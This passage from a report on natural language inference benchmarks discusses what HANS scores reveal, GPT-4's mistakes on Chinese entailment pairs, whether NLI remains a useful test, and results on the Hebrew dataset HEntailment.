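This report has no comparison of this size for HANS, but several smaller results bear on whether HANS scores predict performance elsewhere. Across the hundred BERT models, accuracy on ordinary NLI data was only loosely related to accuracy on HANS. Training BERT on HANS-like pairs also helped it much more with short comparison sentences from another dataset than with long ones.

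GPT-4 rejected most of the non-entailed constituent pairs in HANS but accepted every Chinese pair in which the person had not yet quit the job. The Chinese pairs resemble the HANS constituent pairs because the hypothesis is the main clause of the premise. GPT-4 could evidently reject an overlapping hypothesis because of a word like "unless" and still accept one that was false because of the tense.

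A low HANS score is more informative than a high one. A low score shows that a model gives wrong answers about simple sentences, and the pattern of errors may show why. A high score shows that the model can handle about thirty kinds of English sentence.

### Is NLI still useful?

One view is that NLI is no longer a useful benchmark. By 2023, GPT-4 nearly matched human performance on the SNLI and MNLI pairs in *TRAM*, and developers rarely report NLI scores when they release a model. Even a perfect score on those pairs would be hard to interpret, because so many of them contain clues to the answer.

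The other view treats NLI more as a general way of testing what a text supports than as a particular dataset. A summary is faithful if its article entails it, and an answer is well founded if the passage entails it. Keinan and Tsarfaty use this connection to build NLI pairs from summaries and answers. They note that others did the same in English by turning SQuAD, a set of reading questions, into the NLI dataset QNLI. A language with no NLI data may therefore already have summaries or reading questions that can be converted into it.

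These two views are compatible, since the first is about old test items and the second is about a format. Two recent small models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 mini, agreed with HEntailment's labels on 80% and 74% of the sample that the two Hebrew speakers judged. Both models did worse than the speakers, though larger models might not.

Good results on old data also don't guarantee good results on new data in the same format. Keinan and Tsarfaty trained six language models on translated MNLI pairs and tested them on HEntailment. The three models that were weakest before training improved by 0.01 to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores of the three strongest fell by 0.26 to 0.29, mostly because of errors on neutral pairs, where the text neither supports the hypothesis nor rules it out.
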